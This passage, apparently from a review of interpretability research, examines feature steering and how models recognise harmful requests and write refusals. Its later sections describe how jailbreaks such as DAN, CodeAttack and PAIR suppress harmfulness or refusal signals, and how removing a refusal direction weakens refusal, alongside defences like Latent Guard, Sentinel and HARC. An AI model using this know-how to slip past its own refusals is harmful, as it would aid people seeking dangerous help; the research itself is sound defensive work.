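For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered hard, adding ten times the activation of the prompt's strongest feature. Let $p$ be the probability of whichever top-20 token then ranks best, $r$ its rank, and $|V|$ the vocabulary size. The score is how much steering increases

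$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

Among 6,800 randomly chosen features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Both scores were low in the layers in between. Few features scored high on both.

A layer-8 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with this feature made the model repeat "school". Later layers responded as if the prompt had ended in "primary", so for them the edit was a read-side change. A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write about a girl with messy hair.

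Features with high scores on both measures often behaved like the "primary" feature. One had "contact" as its top token, but steering with it produced "lenses". Arad and colleagues therefore suspect that such features are less suitable for steering, despite their high output scores.

A low output score means only that the feature does not promote the tokens in its own projection. The feature may still affect the output in other ways.

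### How much the output score improves steering

Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how often its top 20 tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average count rose from 0.5–0.6 for all features to 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Features in the later layers already averaged about 0.8, so depth explains part of the gain. The test also favours the output score, because both measures use the same 20 tokens.

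AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean. The comparison below uses Gemma-2-9B and includes ReFT-r1, which learns steering directions from labelled examples, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added weight matrices.

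| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that the filter improved the score two- to threefold over the original AxBench results, but the improvement over their own unfiltered rerun was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the difference comes from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the rating model. The filter also drops the concepts whose features score poorly, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the baseline averages do.

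### A perfect probe that steers poorly

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared methods for predicting and controlling what a model writes. They trained probes to recognise ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B. Every probe classified all of its test sentences correctly.

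They then used the probe directions to make the models mention these topics in answer to open-ended prompts, and compared the results with those from steering vectors, autoencoder features and two methods based on vocabulary projection. The projection methods convert the residual stream into token scores, raise the score of a word such as "yoga", and convert the result back. One uses the unembedding directly, and the other first applies a learned correction for each layer.

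The projection methods made the models mention the topic about 50% and 60% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as usual. Probes, steering vectors and autoencoder features needed much larger edits to reach reasonable success rates, and their outputs were less coherent. Asking the model to mention the topic worked better than any of the edits.

The edits based on autoencoder features were also nearly perpendicular to the vocabulary-projection edits, even where both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that autoencoders, probes and steering vectors tend to represent text the model has already read, whereas vocabulary projection concerns the next word.

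The difference between detector and pattern can't fully explain these results, because the steering vectors also needed large edits. They were differences between averages, which recover the correct direction in the two-coordinate example. The direction that represents having read about yoga may differ from the one that makes the model write about it. The probes could also have learned accidental differences between the contrasting sentences, most of which ChatGPT wrote.

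The success measure favours vocabulary projection because it checks for the same word whose score that method raises. No editing method was consistently reliable for three broader concepts: religion, gendered language and French. The unembedding-based method couldn't be used for French because no small set of tokens represents the language.

### Better labels for autoencoder features

Wrong labels may also cause poor steering. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans instead. Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix this by labelling features with human-tagged posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each feature with the tag whose posts it most reliably identified, removed features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench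 used one strength for all.

On tags from several forums, these features scored about the same on AxBench as the published LoRA result, but lower than prompting. Part of the gain may come from simpler labels, since prompting also scored higher with them. But feature steering nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, so the labels seem to describe what the features cause.

The output-score filter made only a modest difference here. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that features selected mainly for detecting a topic could steer so well. The features may have steered well because the topics were broad. A post that mentions baseball usually goes on to discuss baseball, so a feature that represents having read about a topic can also make the model write about it. A feature that detects a single word, such as "primary", instead promotes whatever usually follows that word.

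A feature can both detect a concept and steer the model toward it, but detecting the concept well doesn't establish that the feature will steer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production.

### Effects that change with context

A feature may affect the output without pushing it in a consistent direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features in up to 64 contexts each and recorded how every token's score changed. The features came from three types of autoencoder, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

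Some of the features supported operations on the prompt, such as copying a word or applying a rule. The researchers selected such features 239 times, counting a feature separately for each task and autoencoder. Removing the feature changed the token scores in one consistent direction in only 3 of these cases. The researchers could not assign any geometry to 159 cases, and 74 of the other 80 had diffuse effects.

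These features can still be important. In one task, the model had to find the label that the prompt assigned to a pair of words. Removing nine features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features reduced it to 93.6% on average. A feature that helps copy whatever word the prompt contains has to promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another.

Features tied to facts about cities and countries had more structured effects, but rarely a single direction:

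| Autoencoder type | Features with enough evidence | One consistent direction | Several shared directions or other low-dimensional structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Removing a feature always changes the residual stream along the feature's decoder vector. Even if that vector is correct, the effect of this fixed change depends on the rest of the prompt, which alters how the later attention layers, MLPs and normalisation transform it.

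These counts probably understate how consistent the larger feature effects are, because the test compares only the directions of effects and so counts tiny changes as much as large ones. The test also covers only one layer of one model, and removing a feature at its natural strength may have different effects from steering strongly with it. Still, the results support Hoang and colleagues' recommendation to check a feature's effects in many contexts before using it to steer.

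### The subspace-patching illusion

Researchers can also search for a direction that changes the output, instead of starting from what a feature detects. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until patching the activation along it produces the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this method can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

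Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies a number $x$ from input to output:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit contains the number but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0 but would affect the output if anything activated it. The third copies the number to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction $(1,1,0)$ scaled to length one. The hidden activations differ by $(4,0,4)$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$ and gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5, although the patch did not change the third unit, which copies the number to the output. The output changed because the difference in the disconnected first unit led the patch to activate the dormant second unit.

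In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. A feature in these dimensions can detect a concept, but changing it won't steer the model toward that concept.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the name task with Mary and John. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which position the repeated name is in, and later heads use this information to predict the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little. The researchers searched for a position direction in this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8, then measured how much of the score gap between the two names each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

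| What they patched | MLP activations, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. All three patches worked in the residual stream, where the connected part was whatever three of the later heads could read through their query matrices. Even an MLP with random weights had an effective direction, so a patch can evidently work when the layer has learned nothing about the task.

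The illusion also helps explain why ROME can edit facts in layers that don't appear to store them. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's rank-one update is often close to an intervention along a single activation direction. In their tests, removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated almost all of the effect on the new answer. The edit can therefore create a pathway to the new answer without changing where the model stores the old answer.

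### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They regard these directions as a real part of how a network represents information. Activations naturally vary in dimensions that later weights ignore, so a useful direction will often have a disconnected part.

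They illustrate this with the three-unit network. The third unit is the obvious correct direction, but it isn't perpendicular to the disconnected dimensions. When they removed the disconnected part and patched with the shortened vector that remained, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. By this calculation, the correct direction looks illusory too.

This result depends on leaving the vector shortened. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length one, and scaling the shortened vector back to that length brings the output to 5. The same is true of the misleading direction, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the critics' conclusion for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here and that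 rotating the hidden units would swap the roles.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch removed 46.7% of the score gap but changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the gap is the better measure, because several components share the position signal and three shifts of this size would change the answer. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts, so it may only return the other fact's answer. That objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the test used new names and sentence templates.

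The two groups disagree more about the label than about the model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they changed 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream but only 4% by intervening on the MLP activations, and they also concluded that the MLP carries almost none of the position information. For a safety edit, it matters most whether the model normally uses the direction. Patching the whole component helps check this, but it can miss a component whose parts cancel out.

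### Steering before and after an MLP

A vector's effect also depends on where it is added. Adding it before an MLP changes the neurons' inputs, while adding it afterwards changes the output regardless of which neurons fired.

In the worked example, the neuron detects something different from what it writes. It fires on a hostile message (A) and a quarrel in a novel (B) but not on a mildly irritated message (C). When it fires, it writes an insult and an exclamation mark. The table gives the combined output of the neuron and any vector added after it.

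| Steering | Output on A | Output on B | Output on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 1) | nothing |
| Subtract 1.5 from the first coordinate of the MLP's input | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Subtract 2 from the third coordinate of the MLP's output | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −2, 0) |

Steering before the MLP stops the neuron from firing, which also removes the exclamation mark. It stops the neuron from firing on B too, although B contains no hostility, because subtracting a constant lowers the sum that has to pass the threshold. Steering after the MLP keeps the exclamation mark but makes insults less likely on C, where there was nothing to correct.

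Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive the general relationship for gated MLPs. If a small vector $\delta$ is added to the input, neuron $i$'s activation changes by approximately

$$f'(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,(g_i\cdot\delta) + f(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot\delta).$$

Small changes to the read vectors have an effect of the same form, with $\Delta g_i\cdot x$ and $\Delta u_i\cdot x$ in place of the dot products with $\delta$. Steering before the MLP therefore resembles a read edit, except that it uses the same vector $\delta$ for every neuron. Changing the write vectors adds the term $\sum_i a_i\,\Delta w_i$, which has no counterpart in this formula. Steering after the MLP can reproduce this term if the added vector varies with the input as the activations do.

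A third option is to steer after the block, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. In one Llama 3.2 model, MLP outputs were only 40% to 70% as large as the full block output, so steering the MLP alone misses much of what fine-tuning changes. Adila and colleagues trained small, input-dependent edits at this point. On average, the edited models' accuracy was within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters.

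*SHIFT* (2026), a paper on image-generating transformers, gives a related reason to steer a block's full output rather than its update. If two prompts' representations already differ when they enter the block, matching only the updates leaves that difference in place, while matching the full outputs removes it.

If earlier layers and the current MLP both push the residual stream toward an insult along the same direction, steering the full stream can't reduce one contribution without reducing the other. Changing the MLP's write weights can reduce the MLP's contribution alone. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of edit together, with a constraint that kept them from learning the same thing, improved accuracy by up to 3.8% over either alone. They tested task performance rather than safety.

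### Editing a harmful feature found by its examples

Suppose a safety project finds a feature that fires on text about making explosives. The examples that activate it are good evidence that it could help monitor prompts, but much weaker evidence that turning it down would stop the model from giving instructions. The feature might supply information that later layers use to produce a refusal.

Before editing the feature, the project should remove it in many contexts, including direct requests, indirect requests and harmless chemistry questions, and read the complete outputs. A high output score would make the feature a better candidate for steering towards its top tokens, but a low score wouldn't make it safe to ignore, since a feature can affect whole answers without promoting those tokens. The project should also compare the edit with a plain instruction to the model, since plain instructions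 outperformed feature steering in both AxBench and Bhalla and colleagues' study.

The edited feature shouldn't be the main measure of whether an edit worked. In the two-coordinate example, projecting out the detector direction reduced the detector's reading to 0 but left half of the signal where a later component could read it. A monitor built on the edited feature could therefore read 0 while the model still used the concept.

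Making the edit permanent also changes how much it removes. Setting the feature to zero subtracts only as much of the decoder vector as the encoder detects, whereas erasing the decoder direction from the weights removes everything along it. In the example, setting the feature to zero turns $(5,1)$ into $(1,1)$, while erasing the direction gives $(0,1)$. The project would have to test the permanent version again, especially on text where the feature had never fired.

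## Recognising a harmful request and writing a refusal

A refusal takes two steps. Some components detect that a request is harmful, and others make a word such as "Sorry" the most likely start of the reply. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get a harmful request answered, may disguise the harm, or leave it detectable but prevent the refusal. The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. The edit needed to fix either error depends on which step failed.

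### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examines the residual stream at two tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat template's closing markers. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to refused harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to other answered requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse.

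Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

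The first result is stronger, because a vector that simply produced refusals would not produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction might promote "No", a refusal-like word, regardless of what the model represents about harm.

The choice of token can also introduce a confound. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the same position in 75 separately trained models. In 71 of them, a request's last token explained how strongly the request activated the direction. In the paper's data, 84% of harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. A harmfulness direction can therefore partly detect punctuation, unless harmful and harmless requests end in the same way.

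Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal barely changed. Similarly, in the toxicity case, training changed what GPT-2 wrote but left its toxic neurons' weights almost intact. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. On harmful requests disguised by persuasion techniques, Latent Guard was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also starts from the observation that a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it, and proposes a training objective that reinforces refusal while a developer fine-tunes the model.

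### Measuring recognition and writing in each layer

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, asked which parts of a transformer recognise a harmful request and which write the refusal. They studied 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and the same model after post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. The prompts were 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with closely matched sentence structures.

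Recognition was measured with two linear probes per layer, one on the vector that attention adds to the residual stream and one on the vector that the MLP adds. Each probe was trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones on 70 pairs and tested on the other 30. Its test score is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

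Their measure of refusal uses two short lists of tokens. The refusal list $R$ contains "I", "Sorry", "cannot", "unable" and similar words, and the compliance list $C$ contains words such as "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step". For a residual stream $h$, let $z_t(h)$ be the score that token $t$ would get if the model applied its final normalisation and unembedding at that point. The refusal evidence score is

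$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

The refusal writing score of an attention layer or MLP is the RES just after its update minus the RES just before. The researchers average this score over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones.

For example, suppose each list has only one token, so that RES is the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure". On a harmful prompt, an MLP raises "Sorry" from 2 to 6 and lowers "Sure" from 3 to 2. RES rises from −1 to 4, so the MLP's refusal writing score is 5. If the same MLP scores 1 on a harmless prompt, the difference is 4. An MLP that scored 5 on both prompts would have a difference of 0, because it would promote refusal whatever the user asked.

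### What changes after post-training

In all 36 models, probes on attention updates separated harmful from harmless prompts better than probes on MLP updates, averaged over layers. The gap was largest in the early layers. Adding the early attention updates to the residual stream also made the prompts easier to separate there, while adding the MLP updates made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation. The MLP updates did contain information about harmfulness, but the stream may already have contained it when the MLPs read it.

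Post-training did not make harmfulness systematically easier to decode from either kind of update, but it did change refusal writing. The MLPs' refusal-writing score, summed over layers, rose in all 18 pairs, and attention's rose in 12. After post-training, the MLPs' total exceeded attention's in every pair.

| Measure | MLP, before | MLP, after | Attention, before | Attention, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
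| Writing against refusal, relative to writing towards it | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Writing towards refusal, relative to random word lists | 1.10 | 4.20 | 0.77 | 1.63 |

The first row shows that layers cancelled less of each other's refusal writing after post-training, though attention layers still wrote more against refusal than towards it. The second row compares the refusal and compliance lists with 16 pairs of control lists. This comparison rules out the possibility that trained MLPs simply write more strongly in every direction.

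The MLPs' positive refusal writing also occurred later in the network in the post-trained models than in the base models. The final quarter of the network contributed a median of 63.86% of it in the post-trained models, compared with 23.01% in the base models.

But in the main comparison, the post-trained models received a chat template and the base models did not. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated it on six pairs, giving both models identical text and measuring at the same token. MLP refusal writing still rose in all six pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 1.1 to 6.2, though in Qwen3.5-9B only from 0.66 to 1.06. The share from the final quarter of layers rose in only two pairs. The increase in refusal writing is therefore robust, but its shift to the last layers depends on the prompt format.

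### Refusal writing in reasoning models

Six of the Qwen models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmfulness remained decodable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. The MLPs' refusal writing stayed weak at the quarter, half and three-quarter points, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it reached 13.94 at the same point, so the jump doesn't require reasoning text.

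Weng and colleagues interpret this as the model delaying refusal writing until it answers. However, the score is based on words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", which open replies but rarely continue a chain of reasoning. It might therefore miss a refusal that is determined halfway through the reasoning, in a sentence about the model's safety rules. The result locates where the model writes the opening of a refusal, which may come well after whatever determines that it will refuse.

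### Restoring the MLP updates

To test whether the two steps are connected, Weng and colleagues copied the updates of a few attention layers from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on its harmless counterpart, which should push the model towards refusing. They then repeated this while resetting certain later MLP updates to their values from the unedited harmless run. If attention affects refusal through those MLPs, resetting them should cancel much of the push.

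It did in three models without reasoning. The refusal counts are out of 100 harmless prompts, and the last two columns show how much of the shift in RES disappeared.

| Model | Refusals, no edit | Attention copied | MLPs also reset | Shift removed, chosen MLPs | Shift removed, random later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 64.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65.4% | 30.4% |
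| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82.3% | 73.5% |

Resetting attention updates in the same later layers worked much less well than resetting the MLPs. On prompts not used to choose the layers, resetting the MLPs removed 26.5% to 82.8% of the shift. Resetting attention removed at most 19.2%, and in two models it made the shift larger.

This is good evidence that later MLPs account for much of the effect, but it doesn't identify which ones. In Gemma, a random set did almost as well as the chosen set, and the researchers drew only one random set per model. The pattern was weak in Qwen3.5-9B, where resetting the MLPs removed at most 19% of the shift and copying the attention updates did not change the number of refusals.

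The experiment also does not establish what the MLPs respond to, because the copied updates contain everything that differs between the two prompts. Matching the sentence structure reduces these differences, but a request about poison and a request about perfume still differ in topic as well as in harmfulness.

### What the two measures leave out

A successful probe shows only that information is present, as with the topic probes that steered poorly. Harmfulness was just as decodable in the base models, although their MLPs wrote much less refusal. The phrase "harmfulness recognition" may therefore overstate what an AUC measures.

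The refusal writing score has the opposite weakness, because it counts only direct effects on the listed words. Like any vocabulary projection, it is less reliable in middle layers and misses signals that later layers turn into "Sorry". It therefore favours late layers.

Weng and colleagues tested how much the word lists matter. For each of three models, they built three alternative pairs of lists, two of the pairs from the first eight tokens of replies to separate prompts. MLP refusal writing rose after post-training in all 12 combinations of model and lists, and it exceeded attention's in 11. The last layer contributed the most in 11 of the 12. The findings don't depend on one choice of words, but all the lists rely on the same unembedding and on the way replies begin.

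Using a different measure, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards et al., 2026) found that attention layers made the largest individual contributions to a mid-network refusal direction in four models, while MLP contributions were smaller and more diffuse. The two results are compatible if a mid-network direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts mostly reflects recognition. Given both results, the claim that attention recognises harmful requests and MLPs produce the refusal is true only for a particular definition of refusal.

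Both of Weng and colleagues' measures use a layer's output, or update. The probe on attention therefore tests what attention writes, and neither measure examines read weights. Suppose one neuron in a base model fires on dangerous requests but promotes "weapon", while another promotes "Sorry" but fires only on apologies. Post-training could change the first neuron's write vector or the second's read vector. Either change would produce a neuron that promotes "Sorry" on dangerous requests, and the refusal writing score would rise by the same amount.

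### Transplanting weights from a safer model

Copying weights between models lets researchers count refusals instead of choosing words to score. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of two safety-trained models into matching models without safety training. One pair was based on Qwen and the other on Llama, and each model had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

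Their largest test used the Qwen pair, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |
| MLP weights in six of seven blocks | 64 | 23 |

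The MLP weights transferred far more refusal than the attention weights, but also far more over-refusal. In the Llama pair, the MLP weights again transferred more refusal than the attention weights on every benchmark. They transferred no over-refusal on one set of harmless prompts, but that set had only five prompts.

These counts are not ordinary refusal rates, because the researchers kept only harmful prompts that the safer model refused and the other answered, and filtered the harmless ones in a similar way. The MLPs also contain several times as many weights as the attention layers in both architectures, so part of their advantage may come from copying more of the safer model.

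Zong and colleagues emphasise layers 8 to 11, which their step-by-step search chose first in all six runs. The evidence for this emphasis is weaker than it sounds. On the 100 harmful prompts, these layers led the next best block by only 13 refusals to 11. In one of the six runs, no single block produced any refusals, so a tie-break based on other safe answers decided the order.

One method points to a block about a third of the way up the network, while the other places refusal writing in the final quarter. These results are hard to reconcile unless the methods measure different things. They probably do, because a transplant's effect also includes signals that only later layers turn into a refusal.

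The blocks also interacted. Copying six of the seven MLP blocks gave slightly more correct refusals and ten fewer false ones than copying all seven. A developer therefore can't assume that copying more safety-trained weights makes a model safer, or that the same weights produce correct and false refusals.

Transplanting an MLP moves all three of its matrices together, so it can't separate the effects of reading from those of writing. Copying only the output matrix, or only the two input matrices, would be a more direct test, though matrices trained together may not work well when separated.

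### Strengthening refusal at the point of writing

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* showed that removing a direction from a model's write matrices can weaken refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) instead added a refusal direction to make jailbreaks fail. Their main model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, has no attention and passes information between tokens through a running state. They also tested transformers and two other architectures.

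One method estimates a direction as the average difference between a layer's outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, measured before the model adds those outputs to the residual stream. A separate probe checks each prompt, and if it detects harm, the method adds the direction throughout the reply. For jailbreaks that make the model begin its reply with agreement, the method reduced the share of successful attacks on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%.

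A control separated where the direction was estimated from where it was added. The percentages are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Direction estimated in | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | Layer output | 6% | 15% |
| Layer output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The first two rows do not differ clearly in either model. The stream is a sum, so the two placements are the same operation unless another component reads the stream between them. In Mistral, an MLP does this after the attention output, but Falcon-Mamba's layers have no separate MLP.

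The third row is worse because its direction is worse, and adding that direction tended to garble the text. When a related method steered Falcon-Mamba in this way, fewer than one in ten replies to harmful prompts were coherent, and the judging model classified the garbled ones as successful attacks. Where a developer measures the direction therefore matters, since a layer's own output gave a usable one and the accumulated stream did not.

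The detector reduces over-refusal. Without it, the method blocked the same share of attacks but refused 86% of harmless prompts with alarming wording. Adding the detector cut this to 12%, the same as in the undefended model. This test was easy because the detector was trained on prompts of this kind. On a harder set of harmless prompts, over-refusal was 46.3%.

A rule that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired did about as well as the steering, with 47.5% over-refusal on the harder set. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that their steering adds no protection beyond this rule. Whether the defence is usable depends on the read-side condition that triggers the write-side edit, which produces the refusal.

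When Bosco and Srinivasan trained their detector only on plain prompts, it learned to recognise jailbreak templates instead of harmful requests. In both transformers, it fired on every harmless request wrapped in such a template. Adding wrapped harmless requests to the training data fixed this in every architecture except in one part of a hybrid model.

### Which step a jailbreak defeats

*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured harmfulness and refusal directions for three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harmfulness signal active but suppressed the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both. PAIR, which rewrites the request repeatedly, suppressed the harmfulness signal, and the model answered even though the refusal signal was active.

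The harmfulness signal often returned while the model was answering. After DAN and PAIR prompts, it was about as strong as in other harmful answers. After CodeAttack, it was weaker but still distinguishable from the signal in harmless text. The harmfulness and refusal directions also both vary with depth. They were nearly perpendicular in late layers but closely aligned around layer 12, so a probe in the middle of the network may be unable to distinguish recognition from refusal.

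Weng and colleagues made a similar diagnosis with Sentinel, which gives each prompt two scores. The perception score averages the outputs of the harmfulness probes over selected attention layers, and the decision score averages refusal writing over selected MLPs. ReNeLLM, which disguises requests as tasks such as completing code, had the highest success rate, and its prompts had the lowest perception scores. PAIR's prompts had higher perception scores but weak refusal writing.

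The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about PAIR. Chua and colleagues found that, by their measure, it stops the model from recognising a harmful request, while Weng and colleagues found that, by theirs, it mainly stops the model from writing a refusal. They used different models, prompts and layers, so both could be right about the cases they tested. But a developer who relied on only one of the measures might try to fix the wrong step.

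Sentinel also runs a classifier on both sets of layer scores before the model replies, and uses the result to add a safety reminder, a helpfulness reminder, both or neither to the prompt. Weng and colleagues tested this on eight models. They chose jailbreaks that had succeeded and harmless requests that the models had refused, so the error rates without a reminder are high.

| Method | Jailbreaks answered | Ordinary requests refused | Over-refusal prompts refused |
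|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% |
| Safety reminder | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% |
| Helpfulness reminder | 68.22% | 0.00% | 59.95% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.58% | 1.08% | 92.53% |
| Sentinel, perception only | 39.94% | 0.00% | 74.32% |
| Sentinel, decision only | 37.15% | 0.26% | 67.47% |
| Sentinel, both scores | 35.17% | 0.13% | 55.72% |

Using both scores gave the best average, though two other methods stopped more jailbreaks. The gain from combining the scores shrank when the researchers reduced each set of layer scores to one number. None of the alternatives was a classifier trained on the ordinary residual stream, so the results don't establish that Sentinel works because it separates recognition from writing. Even at its best, Sentinel left more than half of the over-refusals in place.

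### What each failure calls for

To see why the diagnosis matters, suppose the model writes a refusal signal in proportion to a harmfulness signal and refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 1. The ratio of the refusal signal to the harmfulness signal is the gain, which measures the strength of the write side.

| Request | Harmfulness signal | Written at gain 0.4 | Written at gain 1 | Written at gain 6 |
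|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 12 |
| Harmful but disguised | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Harmless but alarming | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

At a gain of 0.4, the model detects the harm in the plainly harmful request but still answers it. This is a write-side failure, and raising the gain to 1 fixes it without causing over-refusal. The model fails to recognise the disguised request as harmful. It would refuse this request only at a gain above 5, where it also refuses the harmless one. A read-side repair is better, for example training the model on disguised requests until their signal exceeds that of harmless ones.

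Chua and colleagues try to repair both steps. Their fine-tuning method, HARC, uses the loss

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

on harmful prompts, where the two $p$ values are the cosines of the stream with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and $m$ is a target level. On harmless prompts, a matching loss pushes both cosines down to zero or below. The same losses apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply, where a signal that was missing from the prompt may appear.

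The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and over-refusal fell below the original models' level. Chua and colleagues say the method couples recognition to refusal, but the loss only raises both signals on the same prompts, and the method also trains directly on refusal text. It may therefore strengthen recognition and refusal separately without making refusal depend on recognition. They tested attacks made through prompts, but not attacks by someone who can change the weights.

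Over-refusal also has more than one possible cause. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the stream at the end of a wrongly refused request still resembled that of other harmless requests, which points to the write side. Weng and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests had higher perception scores than correctly answered ones, though lower than harmful requests, which points at least partly to the read side.

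*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces one read-side cause of over-refusal to the training data. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". If training pairs the whole request with a refusal, those parts can become refusal triggers too.

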